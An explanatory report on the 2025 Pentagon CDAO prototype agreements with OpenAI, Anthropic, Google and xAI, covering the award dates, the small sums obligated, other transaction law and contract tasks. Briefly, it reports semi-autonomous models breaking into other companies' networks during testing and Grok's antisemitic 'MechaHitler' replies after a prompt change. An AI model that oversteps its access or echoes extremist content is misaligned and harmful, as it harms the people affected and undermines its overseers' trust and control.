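# The 2025 Pentagon AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI

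## What were the 2025 awards, and who received them?

In June and July 2025, the US Defense Department signed agreements with four American developers of large AI models, OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Each company agreed to build prototype AI tools for the military. The government could spend up to $200 million on each agreement, but initially committed only about one per cent of that. All four awards came from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of data analysis and AI across the department.

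The prototypes became the basis of the AI tools the military now runs on its classified networks, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the site obtained through a lawsuit. The move to classified networks ended the partnership with Anthropic, which refused to sign a follow-up deal without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons.

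### The awards and their dates

OpenAI received the first award. The Department of Defense listed it in *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), part of a daily bulletin of the department's larger contracts. The entry describes the work as prototype "frontier AI capabilities" for national security problems "in both warfighting and enterprise domains". "Frontier AI" is the industry's term for the most capable current models, and "enterprise" is the Pentagon's term for the military's administrative side, such as purchasing, personnel and health care. The department used an other transaction agreement, a type of contract outside most federal procurement rules, and expected the work to finish in July 2026.

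Four weeks later, the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) added three more entries in almost the same words. Two of the recipients are easy to recognise, but the third is listed as AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco, and the bulletin does not mention xAI. AIQ Phase can be linked to xAI by elimination, because CDAO named four winners that day and the other three have their own entries.

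| Company | Recipient in the official notice | Agreement number | Date of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | 16 June 2025 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | 14 July 2025 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | 14 July 2025 |
| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | 14 July 2025 |

OpenAI received its award in June 2025, but press accounts often date all four agreements to July. The Intercept, for example, describes them as "originally signed in July 2025". The mistake probably comes from the Pentagon's announcement of 14 July, in which CDAO (2025) named the four companies together, called the whole group "today's awards" and did not mention that OpenAI's was a month old. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* listed OpenAI among that day's winners and also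 mentioned a "similar contract" from June, so a reader would count five awards instead of four.

Procurement records show that OpenAI's agreement began about a month before Anthropic's. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, gives start dates of 16 June 2025 for OpenAI (*HQ08832590012*) and 15 July for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*). The July bulletin has no entry for OpenAI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*, a news report from the time, correctly put OpenAI first and the other three companies in July, but it dated OpenAI's award to 17 June, a day after the official notice.

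### What "agentic AI workflows" means

CDAO said the awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". It did not define the phrase or give an example.

A workflow is the series of steps an office or command follows to complete a piece of work. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes a goal instead of a single question. It breaks the goal into steps, carries them out using other software, such as a database search or a scheduling system, and uses the results to decide what to do next. If a helicopter needs a new part, a chatbot can explain what the part does, while an agentic workflow might search the maintenance records, find which depots have a spare, draft the order and send it to an officer for approval. Agents raise harder questions of supervision than chatbots do because a person sees the result and perhaps none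 of the steps that led to it.

The "mission areas" were very broad. Doug Matty, then the head of CDAO, spoke of using commercial AI for joint military tasks in the "warfighting domain" and also for intelligence, business and enterprise information systems. The official notices describe four separate agreements and do not mention competition for task orders, although Washington Technology reported that the four companies would compete for them.

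### What each company said it would supply

Each company published its own account of the deal. These accounts are sales announcements rather than contract terms, and the details they include differ considerably.

OpenAI (2025) used the award to launch OpenAI for Government, which brought together all its public-sector work, including existing arrangements with NASA, the Treasury, the national laboratories and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Government customers would get its best models in secure environments, hands-on support, advance notice of coming products and, "on a limited basis", custom models for national security. OpenAI gave three examples for the CDAO pilot: improving how service members and their families get health care, making data on programmes and purchasing easier to examine, and supporting cyber defence. It said the project was meant to transform the department's "administrative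 operations", whereas the official notice of the same day put warfighting first. The two descriptions are compatible, but OpenAI's page alone made the project look much more like office automation.

Anthropic announced a two-year agreement. Its staff would work with the department to find where AI could do the most good, then build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on specific material so that it handles that material better. Anthropic would also help defence experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and the two sides would exchange technical findings and performance data. The products on offer included Anthropic's Claude Gov models, which it had built for national security customers and introduced in June. DefenseScoop reported that their uses ranged from operational planning to intelligence analysis.

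Google offered mostly computing infrastructure. In *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, Kelly (2025), a vice president in Google's government business, listed the company's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units; Agentspace, its product for AI agents; and access to its infrastructure across the continental United States. Kelly also listed Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that can run "air-gapped", or disconnected from the internet and all other outside networks. It already had a Top Secret authorisation and had recently gained the Pentagon's Impact Level 6 authorisation. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* explains that systems at Impact Level 6 can hold information classified up to "secret", one step below top secret. Kelly wrote only that the department "may deploy" these products.

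xAI (2025) announced a suite of products for federal, state and local government. The suite included Grok 4, then its newest model, along with search and tool-using features, custom models for national security and science, and engineers with security clearances to help install them. xAI said its models would "soon" be available in classified settings. It also announced that agencies could now buy its products through the schedule of the General Services Administration (GSA), a standing catalogue for federal buyers and a separate matter from the near-free chatbot offers that came later that summer. The suite's name has changed since. The page now has "xAI for Government", but Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* quoted the original text, which had "Grok For Government".

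The four companies' announcements differed widely in what they said about limits. OpenAI stated that every use under the pilot had to fit its usage policies. Anthropic cited "strict usage policies" and "rigorous safety testing" as reasons why Claude suited sensitive work, but did not say that the agreement depended on either. Google promised "responsible" AI but said nothing more about limits. xAI mentioned neither restrictions on use nor safety testing. The announcements show which companies wanted the public to think that conditions applied, but not what the contracts required.

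### What the military already had

Several of these models had reached the armed forces well before the summer of 2025, mostly through other contractors. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a data-analysis company with a large defence business, announced that US intelligence and defence agencies would get the Claude 3 and 3.5 models within Palantir's software, running on Amazon's cloud. At the time of its own award, Anthropic said that Claude was part of "mission workflows on classified networks" through Palantir, and that national security agencies were already using Claude Gov.

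OpenAI's models had a similar route through Microsoft. Washington Technology noted that Microsoft's Azure cloud service with these models had won approval for use at the highest classification level some months before OpenAI's June award.

CDAO was already distributing language models for general use. Staff at the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense could use them through an Army workspace that runs on Ask Sage, a commercial AI platform. The wider department had models embedded in its data systems, including Advana, its main analytics platform, and the Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield and intelligence data for commanders. CDAO did not disclose whose models these were, so its announcement is not evidence that any of the four companies' models were in Maven or the Army workspace at that date.

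The military already had access to this technology before the 2025 agreements. The agreements gave CDAO a direct contract with each developer, whose engineers would help build new tools. xAI was furthest behind, since it was still promising the access to classified systems that Claude and OpenAI's models already had.

### Why xAI's selection drew attention

On 8 July 2025, six days before the announcement, Grok posted a run of antisemitic replies on X, Musk's social network, some of them unprompted. It praised Adolf Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Associated Press' *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler* (2025) reported that xAI deleted posts and that the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, called the chatbot's behaviour "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". It also reported that a Turkish court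 ordered a ban on Grok over vulgar remarks about the country's president, and that Poland's digital minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission.

Musk initially said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Late on 11 July, xAI apologized and gave a fuller explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported. An update on the night of 7 July had restored a set of discarded instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend the politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, the two together led Grok to echo extremism already in a thread when it should have declined to join in.

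If that account is right, the fault lay in instructions written for a public social network, and a military version of Grok would run on different ones. This is only partly reassuring. Earlier in 2025, Grok had kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an "unauthorized modification". Twice in a few months, the company had traced offensive output to a change that nobody stopped before it went live. A military customer would badly want its supplier to control such changes.

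The xAI award also drew attention because of Musk's position in Washington. Writing in Fortune, Mathews (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* that Musk had just spent months cutting federal contracts through the Department of Government Efficiency, and that his company was now bidding for new ones. Musk had also fallen out with President Trump, who in June threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's businesses. The award could therefore look like a favour to an insider or like business as usual despite a feud, but there is no evidence of how CDAO made its choice to support either reading. The Defense Department told Fortune that it was "excited to work" with xAI and the others. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the xAI contract "uniquely troubling" in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, DefenseScoop reported.

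### Usage policies and safety frameworks

A usage policy is a developer's set of rules on what customers may do with its models. Much like the conditions of a software licence, it lists forbidden purposes, and a customer who pursues one of them is in breach. The developer can change the policy. OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" use outright until 2024, according to The Intercept, and the June 2025 agreement would have been very hard to reconcile with that ban. Whether a usage policy binds the Pentagon depends on the contract.

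A safety framework is a set of commitments a developer publishes about its own conduct. The developer commits to testing its models for severe risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to applying particular safeguards once a model reaches a stated threshold of danger. These safeguards may include tighter security around the model or filters on its answers. The tests measure what the model can do, regardless of who the customer is.

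Claude Gov illustrates the difference between the usage policy and the safety framework. Anthropic said in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* that these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and had gone through the same safety testing as every other Claude model. The usage policy determines whether an intelligence agency may use Claude Gov to sift through American citizens' private messages, regardless of the model's greater willingness to read classified files. The safety framework covers whether Anthropic checked, before release, that the model could not walk a user through making a nerve agent. An agency could follow the usage policy while running a model that Anthropic had never properly tested, or use a thoroughly tested model for surveillance that the policy forbids.

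## How much of the $200 million was committed, and under what kind of contract?

The Defense Department committed just under $2 million to each company when it signed, and public spending records show almost no increase since. The department used a type of contract in which most terms are negotiated and which can lead to a much larger deal without a new competition.

### The ceiling and the money behind it

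The $200 million ceiling on each agreement is the most the government can spend under it. The government owes money only after it obligates funds, which means legally committing a specific sum. The Department of Defense's June notice for OpenAI lists an obligation of $1,999,998, about 1% of the ceiling, and its July notice lists the same amount each for Anthropic, Google and xAI. The department therefore committed $7,999,992 of a possible $800 million across the four agreements and had no obligation to spend the remaining $792 million or so.

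The $200 million figure is easy to misread because the notices list each agreement with "a value of $200,000,000" and do not call that amount a ceiling. CDAO, OpenAI and Anthropic all called it a ceiling in their own announcements.

Pentagon contracts often have gaps like this between the ceiling and the amount obligated. The June bulletin also lists an avionics contract with $8.8 million obligated against a ceiling of $2.18 billion, or 0.4%. In July the Department of Defense listed a $464 million contract for running an Oklahoma air base, with $15,000 obligated.

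Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reported the $2 million obligation but still described the OpenAI agreement as a "stark contrast" to large technology contracts that spread a headline sum over many years and guarantee little of it. That contrast has not held up well, because the agreement now runs for two years and the recorded commitment is still 1% of the ceiling. The article also calculated that the full $200 million would equal 2% of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed at the time. The obligated sum is only 0.02% of that revenue, so the initial payment can hardly have been what attracted the company.

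### What the spending records show since

Of the four records, only OpenAI's shows a change in 2026. According to HigherGov, the total rose from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999, and the end date moved from 15 June 2026 to 15 June 2027. HigherGov lists no reason for the extra dollar, which may have been a nominal sum attached to a change in the terms.

HigherGov's *HQ08832590013* lists the original sum and an end date of 14 July 2027 for Google. HigherGov's entry for Anthropic lists the same sum and end date, as does its *HQ08832590015* for AIQ Phase, the company through which xAI holds its agreement.

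| Company | Obligated at award | Latest recorded total | Recorded end date | Date of latest record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1,999,998 | $1,999,999 | 15 June 2027 | 31 March 2026 |
| Google | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 | 14 July 2027 | 15 August 2025 |
| Anthropic | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 | 14 July 2027 | 15 August 2025 |
| xAI (AIQ Phase) | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 | 14 July 2027 | 15 August 2025 |

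All four entries are listed as "open". The last three may no longer be open, since their records predate both the 2026 amendments and Anthropic's break with the Pentagon.

There is good reason to doubt that the records are complete. HigherGov puts the potential value of OpenAI's agreement at $1,999,999 and marks it "100% funded", so the $200 million ceiling appears only in the text of the old announcement. OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of its contract on 6 February 2026 and to a classified-network version on 27 February, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), yet a record updated a month later shows only one more dollar. The department may have added money afterwards, paid through a different agreement or used a classified budget.

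The last possibility is a general problem with figures of this kind. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, points out that defence bodies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending. The public record supports the $8 million figure, but the companies may have earned considerably more from the military.

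The official notices estimate completion in July 2026 for all four agreements, but Anthropic announced a "two-year" agreement and The Intercept gives OpenAI's duration as two years. The records for Anthropic, Google and xAI already showed two-year terms by mid-August 2025. July 2026 was therefore probably when the department expected the first funded stage of work to end, with these three agreements expiring a year later. OpenAI's record originally showed a one-year term ending in June 2026, and only the later extension brought the agreement to two years.

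### How an other transaction agreement works

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets standard contract terms, but other transaction agreements fall outside it. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's spending auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the government and the company as starting from a "blank sheet of paper". They negotiate terms such as who owns the resulting intellectual property, and the company need not set up the special accounting system that many government contracts require. HigherGov lists all four AI agreements as exempt from the federal cost accounting standards and from the requirement for a subcontracting plan.

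The two sides can negotiate limits on the military's use of a model in the same way.

The legal basis is section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. It covers only prototype projects, but these are defined broadly and include "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". Adapting an existing chatbot for military planners would easily qualify.

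The project must then meet at least one of four conditions:

- A "nontraditional defense contractor" or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part.
- All the significant participants outside the federal government are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

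HigherGov lists significant nontraditional participation and no outside funding for all four agreements. A nontraditional contractor can be large and already do defence work. GAO puts Microsoft in this category, with $1.7 billion in obligations under other transaction agreements over four years. Toh and Ayoub note that Google had shared in a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion since 2022.

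If the department expects a prototype to cost more than $100 million and up to $500 million, the head of the contracting office must find in writing that the project meets the conditions and that this form of agreement is essential to its success. The agency's senior procurement executive made that decision until December 2024 and now decides on prototypes above $500 million, for which Congress's defence committees must also receive 30 days' notice. Each of the AI agreements falls in the $100 million to $500 million range if its ceiling counts as the expected cost. The four separate agreements did not require notice to Congress, though a single $800 million agreement would have. Nothing suggests that the department divided the work to avoid giving notice, and four rival companies would have needed separate agreements anyway.

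Some ordinary safeguards still apply, including procurement ethics rules and a requirement that the department use competition "to the maximum extent practicable". A company whose agreement provides for more than $5 million in payments must normally let the head of GAO examine its records. Exceptions include companies that had no other agreement open to government audit in the previous year, and the contracting office can waive the clause if it notifies Congress first. Each of the four agreements has a ceiling forty times the $5 million threshold, but none has had that much money obligated. The ceiling seems to be the relevant figure, because the law refers to what the agreement "provides for".

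### From prototype to production without a new competition

The U.S. Code allows the department to follow a prototype with a production contract for the same company, without inviting rivals to bid. The department must have used competitive procedures to choose the company for the prototype, and the company must have completed the prototype successfully. The department decides what counts as success. It can award the production contract even if the original call for proposals never mentioned production.

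"Production" is a much looser term for software than for a missile, which has to be built in a factory. The law covers any contract to "produce, sustain, or otherwise implement" the results for continued or expanded use, so giving a successful chatbot to more staff could qualify. If the department expects the follow-on contract to cost more than $100 million, a senior official must find in writing that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives, and must notify the defence committees. The official can wait until the award to notify them, which leaves Congress no chance to object beforehand.

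The bulletin that announced OpenAI's award also includes an example of this route. The Navy awarded Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, a contract worth up to $96 million to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners. The Navy held no competition, citing the exception for production that follows an other transaction prototype. It obligated $30.4 million immediately, nearly a third of the maximum.

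An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement" (*Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects*). The prospect of that larger contract gives a company a reason to accept a $2 million prototype agreement.

The spending records list all four agreements as prototypes and show no production awards. OpenAI's models gained access to classified networks in February 2026, and documents obtained by The Intercept suggest that this was done by amending the existing agreement. If no separate production contract exists, the department could put those models into wide use without first determining that the prototype had succeeded. Section 4022 also would not have required it to notify Congress of a large production award.

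### How the department chose the companies

HigherGov lists all four agreements as "competed" and awarded through a "program solicitation", which is a call for proposals. It gives the number of bidders as "not applicable" and doesn't link to the call. The entries don't show who else applied or how CDAO compared the applicants. The day after OpenAI's award, a CDAO official told DefenseScoop that partnerships with other frontier AI companies would follow within weeks, so the department seems to have planned a group of awards from early on.

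The doubts centre on xAI. *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, describes a letter in which she cited press reports that the Trump administration had added xAI to the group late in the process. According to those reports, the department had not considered the company before March 2025, and xAI lacked the track record usual for a defence award. In questions for Hegseth that her office published in September 2025, Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, and whether the Department of Government Efficiency had reviewed it. Another letter from her office, in March 2026, cited NBC News for the account of xAI's late addition.

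These reports do not establish that xAI received special treatment, since a late entrant can win a fair competition. But whether the award was competitive matters legally, because a competitive prototype award later allows the department to skip competition for production. A weak contest in 2025 could therefore shape much larger purchases for years.

### Speed against scrutiny

Supporters of other transaction agreements argue that ordinary procurement drives away companies the military needs. GAO found that such companies worry about intellectual property rights, the time the department takes to award a contract and the cost of special accounting. CDAO mostly cited the companies' talent. The official who spoke to DefenseScoop called access to "top tier talent from partners like OpenAI" critical for building agentic workflows.

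The Trump administration has embraced this reasoning. In March 2025 Hegseth made other transaction agreements the default for programmes on the department's software acquisition track, and the next month Trump signed an executive order telling the department to prefer them more widely. Annual obligations under such agreements had already risen from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024.

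It is harder to tell whether the approach delivers better equipment because, according to GAO, the department does not systematically track the standard production contracts that follow these prototypes. GAO also warned of weaker cost oversight and reduced accountability. Ten of the 18 weapon programmes it examined planned to switch to standard contracts for production, under which officials expected to see more of the contractor's costs and be less likely to overpay.

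Microsoft's agreement to produce augmented-reality headsets for the Army is a cautionary case. It was worth up to $21.9 billion, but after hardware and software problems the Army scaled the programme back and planned a new competition.

At $2 million each, the AI agreements carry little risk of overpayment so far. A more serious objection is that little information about them is public. Toh and Ayoub argue that there is "minimal transparency" around military AI, and that basic facts about which systems the Pentagon is adopting, and how safe they are, are often hidden from Congress and the public. They also question whether the Pentagon can get enough data from proprietary systems to monitor them properly.

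Even the sums can be hard to find. The journalist Jack Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, explains that other transaction agreements do not appear on USAspending.gov, a public website for federal spending. In late February 2026, the main procurement database that includes them began redirecting visitors to a site that requires an account. Poulson's example is an agreement for OpenAI to provide AI training to Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* dates it to October 2025 and shows the full $3.5 million obligated, about 75% more than the recorded commitment under OpenAI's $200 million agreement. Yet the Cyber Command deal attracted almost no public attention for about five months.

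## What did the agreements ask the companies to do?

The agreements asked the companies to act as advisers as well as suppliers. Each company was to help the Defense Department find uses for AI, build and refine prototypes, take part in policy exercises, forecast risks and exchange information with military planners. Much of the wording is the same in all four agreements, according to The Intercept. It quoted the main provisions in September 2026 from documents it obtained through its lawsuit. The government blacked out large parts of those documents before releasing them.

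### The aim and the measure of success

The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces. The Intercept quotes no definition of these terms. In ordinary use, a military advantage is an edge over an opponent, while military utility is usefulness to the forces. Because the three aims are joined by "or", a tool apparently needs to serve only one of them. Software that helps soldiers' families get health care, one of the uses OpenAI described publicly, would be hard to justify as a military advantage but could count as military utility.

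Such a broad aim is hard to test, and The Intercept reports no score or target that a prototype had to reach. The criteria matter because a company whose prototype succeeds can receive a production contract without a new competition.

The official notice of OpenAI's award, which HigherGov reproduces, describes a "fixed amount" agreement, meaning that the department pays an agreed sum instead of reimbursing the company's costs. The contract papers also list deliverables, the items a company must provide in return. Several of these are activities, such as briefings and exercises, and a company could complete them all without showing that any commander had made a better decision. The Intercept does not report whether the department also required proof of a military benefit.

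### Finding uses and building prototypes

Before building anything, the companies and the department had to work out where AI would help. An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop in June 2025 that the company's contract was to "scope" possible uses as well as prototype them. Anthropic had announced a similar task. This work combined the companies' knowledge of the models with the Pentagon's knowledge of its missions and problems. The Intercept's articles do not name any use that a company and CDAO chose together.

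The Intercept found that all four contracts then provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for real problems in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This means trying a model on a task, correcting its faults and trying again. The company supplies the model and the engineers, while the military supplies the task and sometimes the data. Anthropic, for example, planned to fine-tune prototypes on Defense Department data.

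Metz (2026) reported in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*, a New York Times explainer, that the Pentagon used Anthropic's technology under the $200 million pilot to analyse imagery and other intelligence data. This use is hard to separate from Claude's earlier use through Palantir.

OpenAI announced cyber defence as an aim of its pilot but gave no details about the networks involved or what its models would do on them.

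"Autonomous systems" is the least clear of the three areas. The phrase usually refers to machines that can operate without constant human control, such as drones and uncrewed boats, though it could also cover software agents. A language model might summarise a drone's maintenance records, plan its route or help select its target. The quoted wording would cover any of these uses, though their risks are very different.

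The Pentagon described the work in much milder terms publicly. A CDAO official told Breaking Defense in June 2025 that OpenAI would "prototype agentic workflows", which the site compared to virtual personal assistants taking over mundane tasks. Some of the prototypes may well fit that description, but the official's account gave no indication that the contracts also covered intelligence analysis and autonomous systems.

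Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The list of known tasks is therefore incomplete.

Each of the four companies signed its own agreement, and the shared wording does not mean that they worked as a team. The Intercept's account of the papers includes no joint project, although TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* described the rivals as part of "a shared operational plan".

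### Information sharing in both directions

When CDAO announced the awards, GovConWire's *CDAO Partners With Frontier AI Companies to Strengthen National Security Capabilities* reported that they were meant to give the department experience with frontier models and help the companies better understand and meet national security needs.

All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision that puts this into practice. The Intercept describes the exchange as follows:

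| From the companies | From the Pentagon |
|---|---|
| Access to their best large language models | Benchmark datasets for military uses |
| Briefings on model performance, current and likely applications, and future trends | Briefings on operational missions and threats |
| Feedback on the department's strategies for adopting frontier AI | Plans and strategies for adopting AI in future |

The companies agreed to provide what is listed in their column, but the Pentagon's column lists only what its shared material "could include". The department seems to have remained free to decide how much to reveal.

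Benchmark datasets may be the most useful items for an engineer. A benchmark is a set of test tasks, usually with known answers, used to compare models. Public benchmarks might show that a model is good at mathematics or programming, but they give little evidence of whether it can sort intelligence reports or plan a supply route. A company could use the military's own test material to measure those skills and then improve them.

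The briefings on missions and threats could help the companies apply existing products to military problems, and could also "inform development / release of technologies". On a plain reading, what the Pentagon told a developer about its adversaries might influence which models the developer built or when it released them. The passage does not limit this to models made for the military.

The provision also put the companies in the awkward position of advising a customer on how much of their own product to use. Google agreed to "inform DOD and CDAO" strategy on AI, and all four companies agreed to comment on the department's plans for adopting frontier models. They might also see the department's future plans, which would help any supplier preparing its next bid. It makes sense to consult the people who build a technology before buying it, but the department would need other advice to weigh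 against theirs.

After OpenAI's models moved to classified networks in 2026, the company said the Pentagon planned a working group of leaders from AI developers, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff.

A company could advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy under these agreements without knowing how the military used its models. The quoted provision covers missions, threats, test data and plans, but does not mention reports on particular operations. Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. The Intercept reported that he did not know.

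### Exercises, briefings and seminars

Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to conduct "tabletop exercises" with the Pentagon, in which participants talk through an imagined situation and decide what they would do at each stage, without moving real forces. An exercise might begin with an AI agent giving a commander a confident but false warning of an attack. Officers would have to decide how far to trust it, and the company's engineers could explain why a model might make that mistake and how to detect it. The Intercept does not describe the actual scenarios or report what the department learned from them.

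At "technical exchange meetings", the companies would also present how their models performed and how other users had applied them. These presentations overlap with the briefings under the information-sharing provision. The exercises are more demanding for both sides because they test what people would do with a model as well as what they know about it.

Google had two tasks that The Intercept does not report for the other companies. The company was to brief the Pentagon on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", in classified and unclassified settings. It was also to lead several seminars on deploying "responsible AI", a broad term for using AI safely, ethically and with proper supervision.

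Google may not have been the only company given these tasks, since The Intercept introduces the seminars with "for example". Anthropic had also announced that it would help defence experts anticipate adversaries' uses of AI, and Calibre Defence, a defence news site, linked this work to the company's risk forecasting. The contracts may differ more in how they describe the work than in what they require.

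### Testing and refining the models

An amended version of OpenAI's contract also lists as a task the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets", according to The Intercept. The document describes mission models as OpenAI models designed for national security uses, with few refusals. OpenAI and the Pentagon say that the document was a draft and that the final contract omits the wording on refusals.

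The dispute left the task largely unchanged. OpenAI's later agreement of 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks, has a section with the same heading. This confirms that testing and refinement remained part of the deal, but the government redacted all the text under the heading, so the section doesn't show what OpenAI had to do.

Even the earlier document is vague. It lists testing among OpenAI's deliverables, but The Intercept found no explanation of the "problem sets" or of the requests the models were supposed to handle. The pairing of "testing" with "refinement" suggests that the main purpose was to make the models work better on military tasks. That is different from independently checking whether they are safe enough to use, because a model could do well on those tasks and still be unsafe.

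Heidy Khlaaf had called for checks of that second kind soon after the awards. She is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and a former systems safety engineer at OpenAI. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the four companies' commercial models would probably fall short of the usual standards for systems that support critical military work. She also argued that commercial models pose a greater safety and security threat than models built for military purposes. Experimental and research contracts do not always require formal testing or risk assessments, but Khlaaf thought these projects needed them.

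Her concern is more serious for intelligence that commanders use to choose targets, where an error can kill people, than for a program that summarises purchasing records, where an error may waste money or time and a person can usually correct it. The contracts put both kinds of work under one prototype project, so an exemption that makes sense for a small office experiment could also cover far more dangerous uses.

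### Risk forecasting and the conflict of interest

The companies were also to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". Risk forecasting means predicting what dangers future models might bring. In threat ideation, participants brainstorm ways a technology might fail or be misused. The companies contribute their knowledge of models still in development. The Pentagon's contribution is less clear from the quoted passages, though its briefings on missions and threats would give the companies information to use in this work.

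According to the contracts, the reason for this arrangement is that AI developers have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and can see the next wave of technology coming. This would let them help the department understand and reduce the risks of upcoming models and "avoid strategic surprise". In military planning, a strategic surprise is a development that catches a country unprepared and weakens its position. One example might be an adversary suddenly using AI agents to attack military networks.

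The Intercept put this argument to Khlaaf, who rejected it. She pointed to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their semi-autonomous models had broken into other companies' computer networks during testing. In her view, these incidents cast doubt on whether the developers are fit to help build safeguards at all. She also said the developers' risk forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and had favoured "self-beneficial" risks, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence.

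Khlaaf's deeper objection was that the arrangement created a conflict of interest, because the companies have a stake in what they conclude about risk. A developer may lose sales if it finds serious faults in its own model, while warning of an arms race gives the Pentagon a reason to buy more AI, probably from the same small group of companies. Khlaaf wanted independent assessments instead, and said that letting AI companies settle questions of risk with "life-or-death consequences" was a "subversion of democratic processes".

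Risk forecasting under the four agreements may be part of a wider problem. Toh and Ayoub argue that leaders across the defence technology industry are gaining a role in policy on how the government tests and oversees technology they have a financial stake in.

The Pentagon has strong reasons to involve developers on matters of fact. Before a release, a company's own staff usually know more than outsiders about what a new model can do and where it fails. The network intrusions support Khlaaf's point, but they also show how much developers know, because the public learned of them from the companies' own disclosures. If the Pentagon refused to hear from developers, it would be more likely to be surprised.

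The case for relying on the supplier is much weaker when judging how serious a risk is and whether the military should accept it. Those judgements require more than knowledge of the model, and a supplier has an obvious incentive to favour the answer that suits it. An independent assessor with access to the model could check the supplier's claims.

The quoted contract terms do not fully support Khlaaf's charge about democracy. They provide for forecasts and exercises, which are forms of advice that the department is free to disagree with. In practice, though, officials would find it hard to disagree if they had no other source of expertise. The quoted passages do not mention an outside reviewer, but the department could have arranged one separately.

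### How close the collaboration was

Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge research fellow who studies how machine learning affects armed conflict, told The Intercept that the papers appeared to be the first to spell out the extent of this collaboration. Anthropic had already disclosed parts of it in its July 2025 announcement. The papers also revealed the provisions common to all four companies and the companies' role in advising on military strategy for AI.

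Goodfriend describes company engineers as working "in lockstep" with the department on AI for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The exercises and briefings are strong evidence of close collaboration, as is OpenAI's February 2026 amendment, which provides for company engineers to work inside military commands. Goodfriend's description of the purpose goes beyond the quoted contract wording, which mentions warfighting, intelligence analysis and autonomous systems but not specifically targeting or killing.

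The Intercept cites a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". That report supports Goodfriend's view of what the military does with such models. It does not show that the capability came from the 2025 prototype project, because the military also had access to Claude through Palantir.

Goodfriend also argued that the contracts undermine the companies' public statements of values. She said Anthropic and OpenAI have recently spoken of firm limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, long after they signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. This is less of a contradiction than it sounds, because the contract passage concerns refining AI models for problems in the field of autonomous systems, and many such systems are not weapons. A company could help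 a drone navigate while refusing to let its model choose the drone's targets. But the passage does not rule out weapons work, so anyone relying on a company's stated limits would need to find them elsewhere in the agreement.

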